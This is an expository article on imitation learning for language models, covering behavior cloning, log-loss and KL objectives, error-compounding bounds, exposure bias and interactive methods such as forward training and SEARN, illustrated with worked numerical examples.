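# Imitation learning and its relation to preference-based fine-tuning of language models

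## Demonstrations, comparisons and the language model as a decision-maker

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the learner, learns to act from records of how an expert acted. The expert may be a person or another program. The approach suits tasks where the right behavior is easy to show but a formula that scores it is hard to write. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list research on self-driving from 1988 and on helicopter flight from 2004 among its classical uses.

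Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. People read two answers from a language model and pick the better one, and their choices then guide the model's training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method mainly to 2017 experiments in which Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari video games using people's choices between clips of play.

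Developers train chatbots on both demonstrations and comparisons. The two methods are more closely related than their histories suggest. Under some conditions, fitting a model to comparisons amounts to imitation, while under others the methods differ in theory and in measured results. Identifying these conditions requires terms that apply to both methods, which the study of sequential decisions provides.

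### A drive as a sequence of decisions

Suppose a program steers a car and makes ten decisions a second. The information it has at a given moment (the camera image and the speed) is the *state*, and the steering angle it sets is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. The *horizon*, written *T*, is the number of decisions in one episode, so a five-minute drive has *T* = 3,000. The complete record of states and actions in an episode is a *trajectory*. A *cost* scores each step. For example, the cost could be 1 whenever the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise, so the total for the drive would be between 0 and 3,000. Much of the literature uses rewards instead, which are costs with the sign flipped.

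The probability of a whole trajectory τ under a policy π is a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;\times\;p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The policy controls only the factors marked π. The road, the tires and the other drivers determine the rest. But the policy's actions also affect which states come up, and this causes most of the difficulty of imitation learning.

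If *J*(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π, imitation succeeds to the extent that *J*(learner) − *J*(expert) is small. In Foster and colleagues' setup, the learner has only the expert's trajectories and never observes the cost. The expert need not be good, since the difference is zero even for a perfect copy of a mediocre driver.

### Text as a decision process

A language model fits this description if each decision is the choice of one token, which is a word or a piece of one. The state is the prompt plus the tokens of the answer so far, and the action is the next token. For example, if the prompt asks for the capital of France and the model has produced "The capital of", the state is the prompt followed by those three words. If the next token is "France", the new state is the old one with "France" added to the end. The policy is the model's set of next-token probabilities, and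 *T* is the length of the answer in tokens.

Appending is the only thing that ever happens to the state. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe the dynamics of text as deterministic, known and tree-structured. Because they are deterministic, the factors for the road and the tires drop out of the product above, and the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is just

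$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. "Tree-structured" means that two answers that differ in one token never arrive at the same state again. Two cars that take different lines through a bend can end up in the same spot, and a driver who drifts can steer back. A language model cannot delete a token, although it can write a correction after it. For this reason Swamy and colleagues doubt that a standard argument for letting a learner practice, that it meets its own mistakes and learns to recover from them, carries over to text without some means of backtracking.

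The source of the reward is less obvious, since nobody grades individual tokens. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, uses a common convention in which the reward is zero at every token until the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches the length limit, and the whole answer then receives a single score.

That convention suggests a second formulation. *CPGD* (2025), another paper on reinforcement learning for language models, contrasts the token-level process with a response-level one, in which the state is the prompt, the entire answer is a single action and the episode ends after one step. Lambert describes standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in this way, with *T* = 1 and no state transitions. Both formulations assign the same probability to every answer, because the product above connects them. The response-level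 formulation avoids a long horizon but has a very large set of actions. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible 200-token answers has more than a thousand digits. Whether *T* appears in a theorem about language models often depends on which formulation the theorem uses.

When a model holds a long conversation or works through a task with software tools, the state also includes the user's replies and the tools' outputs, which the model does not control. Neither description quite fits this case. Researchers usually treat each turn as one step, and the process is again more like driving.

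### What people supply, and at what price

A *demonstration* is a prompt with an expert-written answer. A *comparison* is a prompt with two answers and a label showing which is better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) illustrate both in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* with a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a short, polite template for the email. The comparison pairs this template with a worse answer, which advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it.

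In practice, both answers in a comparison tend to come from models, often from the learner itself. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) reproduce a real case in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The record does not include the reason, which could be the correct name, the caveat or the greater length.

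Comparisons are quicker to collect than demonstrations. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) gives timings for paid labelers who summarized passages of novels. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary another 4, and comparing two summaries 1.5, so a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison 4. Having labelers make three comparisons per passage spread out the reading time and reduced the measured time to 1.8 minutes per comparison. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports that choosing between summaries of Reddit posts was also much faster than writing criticism of a summary, and that writing an ideal summary took longest.

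Chat answers take even less time to judge. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness, averaging just under a minute per item. Explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes. So people can give the kind of reason missing from the South African example, but explaining a choice takes about five times as long as making it.

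*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* estimates that one comparison yields less than one bit of information and one demonstration potentially thousands, so demonstrations provide far more information even per minute of labor. But most of those bits specify the wording of one acceptable answer among many, and none of them mark an answer as bad. The same project tested the two kinds of data directly on a model with 6 billion parameters. Training on 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. Training on 10,000 of each was clearly better than training on 20,000 demonstrations, and the comparisons took a third as long to collect as the same number of demonstrations. The test covered only one task and one fairly small model, but the same trained labelers produced both kinds of data, which makes it fairer in that respect than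 many such tests.

A demonstration also requires someone who can do the task well. Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer that a writer could supply, and that people often find it much easier to compare two attempts than to write an ideal one. Developers now avoid part of the expense by using a stronger model as the expert. Lambert notes that large synthetic datasets have overtaken small human-written ones on most tasks.

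The usual order of chatbot training follows from these data. In *pretraining*, the model first learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, according to Zeng and colleagues). *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then applies the same objective to demonstrations, and preference fine-tuning follows, using comparisons. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

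### Log loss and the two directions of KL

SFT needs a number for how badly the learner predicts the expert. The standard choice is *log loss*: the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the action the expert took. If the learner gave the expert's token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 (with natural logarithms). At 0.1 it is 2.30. Training picks the policy with the smallest total over all *n* demonstrations and all their tokens:

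$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

Logarithms turn products into sums, so an answer's token losses add up to the log loss of the whole answer. Minimizing the total is therefore the same as *maximum likelihood*, which finds the policy that makes the observed answers most probable. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens because the user wrote them and the learner should not be trained to produce them. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction with this loss as a special case of *behavior cloning*, which is imitation by ordinary supervised learning on the states the expert visited.

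Log loss has a close relative that measures how far apart two distributions are, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. It has two directions. With *p* for the target and *q* for the learner,

$$\text{forward: }\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\qquad\text{reverse: }\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The forward direction averages over what the target does, and the reverse direction averages over what the learner does. Suppose the expert opens half of its replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and no other opening token is possible. Four learners score as follows.

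| Learner's probability of "Hello" | Average log loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 2.31 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite | 0.69 |

In each row with finite values, the log loss exceeds the forward KL by 0.69, apart from rounding. This difference is the expert's unpredictability, which does not depend on the learner. Minimizing expected log loss on demonstrations therefore minimizes forward KL from the expert to the learner.

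The last row shows why the direction matters. A learner that never says "Hi" has an infinite forward KL, because it gives no probability to something the expert says half the time. Its reverse KL is only 0.69, because the expert might also have said anything the learner says. If instead the expert says "Hello" 99 times in 100 and the learner splits evenly, forward KL is 0.64 and reverse KL is 1.61. Forward KL is large when the learner omits what the target does, and reverse KL is large when the learner does what the target almost never does. A learner too limited to match its target exactly will therefore spread out its probability when minimizing forward KL and concentrate it when minimizing reverse KL.

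Minimizing forward KL requires only samples of the expert's writing, while minimizing reverse KL requires samples from the learner and the probability the target assigns to them. Another model can provide those probabilities, but a human writer cannot. In preference fine-tuning, reverse KL usually appears as a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, typically the model produced by SFT. Swamy and colleagues write fine-tuning in general as the sum of a forward KL from the data to the policy and a weighted reverse KL from the policy to the reference. The names vary across the field (Zeng and colleagues call the same penalty "forward"), so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

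### Reductions

Log loss measures prediction, and a *reduction* is the tool for determining whether a small log loss implies a small driving cost. *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues, 2005) informally defines a reduction as a learning machine that solves one task with black-box access to a solver for another. It turns examples of the hard problem into examples of the easy one, runs the solver, and converts the solver's predictions back. A reduction is error-limiting if it guarantees that the error on the hard problem is at most *g*(ε), where ε is the solver's error on the problems that the reduction created and *g* is a continuous function that never decreases and has *g*(0) = 0.

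The textbook case is sorting items into *k* classes with one yes-or-no classifier per class, trained to tell whether an item belongs to it. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) bounds the combined classifier's error rate at (*k* − 1)ε, where ε is the average error rate of the yes-or-no classifiers. With ten classes and ε of 1 percent, the bound is 9 percent.

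The guarantee is relative, so it holds without assumptions about where the examples come from but doesn't ensure that the solver will do well. It can also be too weak to be useful. With ten classes, a classifier that always answers "no" is right nine times in ten, so ε is only 10 percent, but the bound on the combined error is 90 percent, the same as the error from blind guessing. The problem is worse when the yes-or-no questions are inherently noisy and no classifier could achieve a low ε. *Regret reductions* address this by carrying over only the avoidable error, the excess above the lowest error any predictor could reach.

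In imitation learning, the hard problem is to act at low cost over *T* steps, and the easy one is to predict the expert's action from the state. The bound then has to account for both *T* and ε, and how fast it grows with *T* is a main point of comparison between imitation methods. The states on which ε is measured also matter. In the ten-class problem, the classifier's answers don't affect which items come next. But a learner that steers slightly wrong changes its own next state, and after enough such steps the camera shows a view of the road that appears nowhere in the expert's drives.

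## Copying the expert by supervised learning, and how errors grow

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation, and it ignores the fact that the learner's actions change its next states. The procedure is short. Record *n* episodes of the expert. Cut the recordings into pairs, each with a state and the action the expert took there, and treat the pairs as unrelated examples. Fit a policy to them with any supervised learning method, then let that policy act alone. In the most basic version, training minimizes the share of recorded states in which the policy's action differs from the expert's:

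$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s_t^i)\neq a_t^i\}$$

Suppose a trained policy picks a different action from the expert in only a fraction ε of the states in fresh recordings of the expert. When the policy runs for an episode of *T* steps, it can make far more mistakes than the roughly *T*ε expected from that error rate.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical guarantee. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

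$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$$

The proof is easiest for a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose differently from the expert at step $t$ of the expert's own drive. The average of these probabilities over the $T$ steps is $\varepsilon$, so their sum is $T\varepsilon$.

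1. Put the expert in one car and the learner in an identical one, with the same starting point and the same traffic. Until their first disagreement, the two cars pass through the same states and pay the same costs.
2. Up to that moment the learner is still in states that the expert visits, where its error rates are the $\varepsilon_t$. The probability that they have disagreed by step *t* is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t$, which is never more than *T*ε.
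3. After a disagreement, ε gives no information about the learner, because it describes states the learner may have left for good. At worst the learner pays 1 at every later step and the expert pays 0. The expected extra cost at step *t* is then at most *T*ε.
4. There are *T* steps, so the total extra cost is at most *T* × *T*ε.

An example shows that the loss can really be this bad. Suppose the learner slips with probability 0.001 at each step, and every step from the slip onward costs 1 (the car has left its lane and never finds the way back). The expert never slips. The probability of being off the road at step *t* is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and adding this up over the episode gives

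$$J(\text{learner})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]=T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

| Horizon *T* | Expected cost if a slip lasts one step | Expected cost if it lasts to the end | Bound *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 2,051 | 9,000 |

Making the episode ten times longer, from 100 to 1,000 steps, multiplies the number of steps the learner spends off the road by 75. At 3,000 steps, the length of the five-minute drive, the bound is useless because it exceeds the total number of steps, but the learner still spends two thirds of the drive off the road.

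At short horizons the cost is about half the bound, because the average mistake comes halfway through. A learner that makes all of its mistakes at the first step does worse, because it errs there with probability *T*ε and then incurs a cost of *T*, for a total of $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes this formula from an example in the 2010 paper. Apart from the small correction $\varepsilon T J(\text{expert})$, no better bound in terms of ε and *T* alone is possible.

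They also quote a result by Kääriäinen (2006) that is closer to text. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It errs at rate ε when it reads the correct previous item, but at test time it reads its own output. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

The formula applies to a sequence with two possible symbols, where one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake makes the outputs correct again. With ε = 0.001, it gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000.

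In all of these examples, the learner cannot recover from a mistake. Real drivers can steer back, and the DAgger algorithm uses this by asking the expert what to do in states the learner reached. Plain cloning does not get these corrections, and for years the quadratic bound was the main theoretical argument against it.

### What changes with log loss

The bound does not specify how small ε becomes after training on *n* demonstrations of length *T*. The usual approach was to show that ε shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* and then multiply by *T*², which gives an extra cost of order *T*²/*n*. Foster and colleagues point out that neither step can be improved by itself. But the worst cases for the two steps cannot occur together. After training, the error rate can be as high as 1/*n* only if the mistakes are concentrated in a few rare episodes, while an extra cost of *T*²ε requires mistakes spread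 thinly over many episodes, with each mistake ruining the rest of its episode.

Their analysis handles both steps at once, under three conditions. Training minimizes log loss. The expert's policy belongs to the class Π of policies that the learner can represent, which theorists call *realizability*. And the learner shares its parameters across steps, as a transformer does when it uses the same weights for every token. Write *R* for the range of the total cost of an episode, and measure the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories with the squared *Hellinger distance*,

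$$D^2(p,q)=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{p(\tau)}-\sqrt{q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that

$$J(\text{learner})-J(\text{expert})\le 4R\,D^2\le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and the final inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. *T* does not appear. If each step can cost up to 1, then *R* = *T* and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. If the total is normalized to lie between 0 and 1, as when a whole answer gets a single score, the loss does not depend on the horizon at all. For example, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4 percent of *R* at any length. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so |Π| has to give way to other measures of complexity.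 For a model that is linear in *d* fixed features, *d* roughly replaces the logarithm.

The proof counts episodes that contain any disagreement instead of counting wrong steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert would choose differently somewhere along a trajectory. Without a disagreement the two trajectories are identical, so the extra cost is at most *R*ρ. ρ is the same whether the learner chooses the actions or the expert does and the learner only names the action it would take, because the two trajectories match until the first disagreement. This symmetry avoids the covariate shift in step 3 of the older proof, since a probability measured on the expert's states carries over to the learner's states without a factor of *T*. The remaining step is to show that ρ is at most 4*D*². Minimizing log loss keeps *D*² small because it is maximum likelihood on whole trajectories.

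The car that ran up a cost of 368 had a slip rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps. This is possible, but a learner that meets the three conditions would slip that often only after very few demonstrations. Suppose the slips come from a kind of state that the learner gets wrong and that turns up once in 1,000 steps on average. Then 63 percent of the 1,000-step demonstrations contain such a state, and each of these exposes the fault during training. The chance that 20 demonstrations all miss it is about two in a billion. Longer demonstrations catch rarer faults, so the error rate that can escape notice falls roughly as 1/(*nT*). Multiplying this by *T*² gives *T*/*n*.

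Sharing parameters across time steps is essential here. If each time step has a separate policy, ln|Π| grows in proportion to *T*, and the quadratic dependence returns.

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learners that can query the expert in any state they reach. On some problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every such learner has a loss of at least a constant times *T*/*n*. For example, suppose an episode starts in a rare state with probability 1/*n* and stays there to the end, and each wrong action there adds 1 to the loss. In *n* episodes, the learner has about a 37 percent chance of never seeing the rare state. Its actions can't take it there to query the expert, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess adds a loss of *T* in an average of one out of *n* future episodes. Queries can still help with particular policy classes, but no interactive method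 beats cloning on every class that meets the conditions.

The result is weaker for a stochastic expert, which includes any human writer. A single observation can expose a wrong answer to a question that has only one right answer, but telling a coin that lands heads half the time from one that does so 51 percent of the time takes on the order of 10,000 flips. The extra cost now shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$ instead of 1/*n*:

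$$J(\text{learner})-J(\text{expert})\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln|\Pi|}{n}}+R\ln n\,\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the costs still to come, and it is at most *R*². When total costs are normalized, the bound again does not depend on the horizon. If each step can cost up to 1, reaching a fixed accuracy can take a number of demonstrations proportional to *T*², even when the learner can query the expert. But σ² and the number of demonstrations needed grow only in proportion to *T* if no single choice matters much. Much of the randomness in writing, such as whether a reply opens with "Hello" or "Hi", probably has little effect on later costs.

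Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks. In each, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so the policies it could represent included the expert's. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, with the expert's reward normalized, the learner's shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk. It fell slightly in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples. In a simple driving game, the shortfall rose a little with the horizon.

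In the text experiment, a small GPT-2-style transformer imitated another one at closing brackets in the right order. Here, unlike in the other experiments, the shortfall grew with length for a fixed number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer bracket strings require a more complex expert and therefore a larger class of policies. The size of the expert's weights, which they use as a proxy for complexity, did grow with length, and grew much less in the driving game. That fits the theorem, but the proxy is rough, and the experiment doesn't show how much length matters for real text.

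### Where the guarantee fails

Realizability is the hardest condition to satisfy. No model exactly represents the distribution of all text on the internet, and a small model trained to copy a large one usually can't match it. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when realizability fails, which is called *misspecification*. They show that even when the best policy in a class is close to the expert on whole sequences, log-loss training can pick one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to *T*.

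A model with lower log loss can get fewer long answers right. Suppose each prompt has one correct answer. Model A reproduces it perfectly on 99 percent of prompts, but on the other 1 percent it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.01. Model B gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 on every prompt. The average log loss per token is 0.046 for A and 0.010 for B, so training favors B at every answer length. With one-token answers, both are wrong about 1 percent of the time. With 100-token answers, A still gets 99 percent entirely right, while B gets only 37 percent. Log loss penalizes A heavily for its rare, confident failures and B only lightly for its small chance of error on each token, but that chance compounds over a long answer.

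A different loss could help only partly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimizes a sum of per-token losses must lose a factor proportional to *T* on some problem, even with unlimited data. They call this the next-token prediction barrier. In the problem used in the proof, the best policy differs from the expert by only $2^{-T}$, so the error is negligible even when multiplied by *T*. The barrier therefore seems less worrying in practice than the weakness specific to log loss, which appears at realistic error sizes.

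The data contain enough information to avoid error growth altogether. The ρ-estimator, a statistical technique, does this by comparing candidate policies on entire trajectories, but it requires a nested optimization that is impractical for large models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the dependence on length, even for a simple family of linear next-token models. When there are only two possible tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor from *T* to *T*/*K* for any constant *K*.

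The trajectory argument depends on the learner matching the expert exactly, which almost never happens when actions are continuous. A steering angle of 2.01 degrees instead of 2.00 counts as a disagreement, so ρ is close to 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the harm can then grow exponentially with the horizon. This holds even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. In their construction, the learner cannot distinguish two systems well enough from their demonstrations, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations accurately destabilizes one of them.

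Common practices in robotics avoid this failure. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this type and found that cloning with squared error did badly. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved them further. Sending no control signal eventually beat every learned policy on this system. Expert data that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent the failure, but when the system is unstable, there are some tasks on which every method that learns from recordings alone fails. These are worst cases, and Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth in error. Tokens are discrete, so language models avoid this failure unless they also control something continuous.

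The last limit is imperfect optimization. If training stops short of the minimum log loss, the extra cost rises by *R* times the excess loss, with no further factor of *T*. Cloning that only counts disagreements is more sensitive to imperfect training, since a similar excess can raise the extra cost by *RT* times its size. But the excess in the log-loss result is for a whole trajectory. If a model falls short by a fixed amount on each token, the excess grows with the length of the answer, so the extra cost still depends on the horizon through the training error.

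### Exposure bias in text

Language-model researchers noticed the same problem independently. During training, a model predicts each token from a prefix that a person wrote, a practice called *teacher forcing*. When it generates text, it conditions on its own earlier tokens instead. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*, and it is a form of covariate shift specific to text.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, explicitly treated teacher forcing as behavior cloning. They applied the classical range for accumulated error, from *T*ε if errors do not spread to *T*²ε in the worst case. They then measured where the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 fell in this range by having it continue 20,000 Wikipedia excerpts to a length of up to 512 tokens. Because human writers cannot report their next-token probabilities, they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text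 in place of the expert.

The measured error grew faster than linearly. It exceeded *T*ε by 61 percent when the model always chose its most probable token and by 39 percent when it sampled from its probabilities. Sampling from a flatter version of those probabilities reduced the excess to 25 percent. Always choosing the most probable token also led to loops, such as one in which the model kept repeating a sentence about a blockade.

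At these lengths the *T*²ε bound would permit an excess of tens of thousands of percent, so an excess of 25 to 70 percent is much closer to no accumulation than to the worst case. The excess also varies almost threefold depending on how tokens are chosen from the same trained model, so training is only part of the cause. Arora and colleagues nevertheless describe the growth as near-quadratic and as confirmation of the theory. Their more durable finding is that *perplexity*, the exponential of the average log loss per token, tracked the per-step error almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.9997) but was a poor guide to the error accumulated during generation (0.40). Perplexity is measured on human-written prefixes, so it does not detect what happens after a model's own mistakes.

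Researchers disagreed at the time about the size of the effect. He and colleagues had reported in 2019 that language models recover from their own errors. Later tests mostly study *distillation*, in which a student model imitates a stronger teacher. The measurement is cleaner in this setting because the teacher's probabilities are available for any prefix. *DistillLens* (2026) still uses the excess-error measure from 2022. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studied a student that handles images as well as text, and found that the gap between its accumulated error on reference answers and on its own answers widened with length. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that errors accumulate rapidly in a 4-billion-parameter student of two much larger reasoning models. It also finds that the teacher's predictions become less reliable on the student's text, which matters for methods that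 use the teacher to correct the student. All of these students are weaker than their teachers, so they are in the misspecified case, where theory leads us to expect errors to grow with length.

### Do token errors doom long outputs?

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has given the best-known argument that they do. Let *e* be the probability that any one token leaves the set of acceptable answers. An answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which goes to zero as *n* grows. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites the usual illustration, in which a 1 percent error rate makes a 100-token answer correct only 37 percent of the time. LeCun repeated the conclusion at a New York University seminar in September 2025 and proposed a different architecture, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

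The argument that errors compound exponentially in autoregressive models assumes that the error rate *e* is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone, as with a car that never gets back on course (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). Under these assumptions, half of all answers are still correct at about 70 tokens if *e* is 1 percent, and at about 700 if it is 0.1 percent. For half of all 100,000-token outputs to be correct, *e* would have to be about 7 in a million.

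Most of the dispute concerns recovery. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance at each step of getting back. Applied to the car, with slips at 0.001 per step and a 5 percent chance of recovery at each step off the road, the expected cost at *T* = 1,000 drops from 368 to about 19, and it grows only linearly from then on. Miranda proposes checking which curve fits real systems, especially those with a verifier such as a proof checker that can reject a bad step, but reports no measurements. Theories that predict decline with length often assume there is no recovery. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, measures errors so that later tokens can never undo an earlier one.

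Language models can recover from mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* notes that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong answer, identify the mistake and end with the right answer. This refutes the claim that the chance of a correct result can only fall as the output gets longer.

It does not settle whether models drift. Another participant replies that any fixed difference per token between the model and human writers makes a long generated text exponentially less probable than a typical human one, so the model reaches contexts that its training examples do not cover. A third answers that an improbable text can still make sense, since the model does not have to reproduce one particular document. That seems right for an essay, where many continuations are acceptable, but it is less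 reassuring for a proof or a program.

Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the assumption of equal error rates. They cite measurements in which only about 9 percent of tokens depend strongly on distant context, and argue that errors on these "key" tokens determine whether a long output succeeds. With 1,000 tokens, 90 of them key, and a 1 percent error rate on each key token, the probability of success is about 40 percent, against 0.004 percent if every token had that error rate. If the share of key tokens stays constant, the probability of success still decays exponentially with length, but more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing, which would avoid exponential decay. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

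They also point to majority voting, which raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points when a model answered each problem several times. They argue that uniformly compounding errors would have produced many failures instead of a better majority answer. The literature review in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that voting helps because a single run is unreliable. The gain shows that different runs go wrong in different places, which is compatible with either view of what happens within one run.

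A mismatch arises whenever a model trained only on other people's output builds on its own, so models that don't generate text left to right may have this problem too. Masked diffusion language models, for example, start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over several rounds. *MemDLM* (2026) compared such a model's loss on partly masked reference answers with its loss on answers it had partly filled in itself, and found that the ratio rose steeply toward the end of generation.

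A cloned model learns little about recovering from mistakes unless its data show the expert making mistakes and recovering from them. One LessWrong commenter observes that the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model can learn to continue correctly after making a slip itself. Published scientific papers rarely include the author's wrong turns, so a model trained on them sees few examples of how to recover from one. The same 2026 review cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that models did not reliably correct their errors even when asked to.

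## Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Pilots who demonstrate how to fly a small drone through a forest turn away from trees early. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) reports that most of their recordings therefore show straight flight with trees off to the side, so a drone already heading for a trunk has almost nothing to copy. In *interactive imitation*, the learner acts and the expert provides the missing examples by giving the right action for the states the learner reached.

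### A separate policy for each step

Ross and Bagnell proposed the simplest version, *forward training*, in 2010. It trains one policy for each of the *T* steps, in order:

1. The expert labels the starting states of many episodes, and supervised learning fits policy 1 to these labels.
2. Policy 1 takes the first step. The expert labels the resulting states, and policy 2 learns from them.
3. Policies 1 and 2 take the first two steps, the expert labels the next states for policy 3, and so on up to step *T*.

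Policy 1 is final before policy 2 starts learning, so policy 2 trains on the distribution of states it will meet in use. If policy 1 tends to steer too far right, the training data for policy 2 include cars that are too far right, along with the expert's corrections. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains that a learner with an error rate of ε at each step therefore makes only about *T*ε mistakes in an episode of *T* steps.

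But a five-minute drive would need 3,000 policies. Each one learns only from its own data, so policy 1,200 has to learn about bends from scratch. Training also can't stop early, because the later steps would have no policy.

### Mixtures of policies

A year earlier, *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) had introduced SEARN, which also trained one policy for all steps. SEARN was designed for outputs with many linked parts, such as a grammatical tag for every word of a sentence. In the tagging example, the expert is a simple program that reads the correct tags from the training data.

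SEARN starts with this expert as its current policy. In each round, the current policy tags the training sentences. At every position, SEARN tries each possible tag, has the current policy tag the rest of the sentence, and records how much worse the result is than with the best tag. SEARN then trains a classifier on these differences. At each step, the new policy uses the new classifier with probability β and the old policy otherwise. After many rounds, the policy rarely uses the expert, and SEARN removes it entirely.

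The proof depends on a small β. If the new classifier acts only once in an episode, the change in loss is exactly what SEARN measured. If it acts twice or more, the measurements no longer apply, but the probability of this is at most β²*T*²/2. One round therefore gives

$$L(\text{new})\le L(\text{old})+T\beta\,\ell+\tfrac12\beta^2T^2c_{\max}$$

where ℓ is the classifier's average excess cost and $c_{\max}$ is the worst possible loss. With β = 1/*T*³ and 2*T*³ ln *T* rounds, the final policy's loss exceeds the expert's by at most 2*T*ℓ ln *T* plus a small term. For a sequence of 100 steps, that means 9.2 million rounds. Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic and in practice chose β by testing on held-out data.

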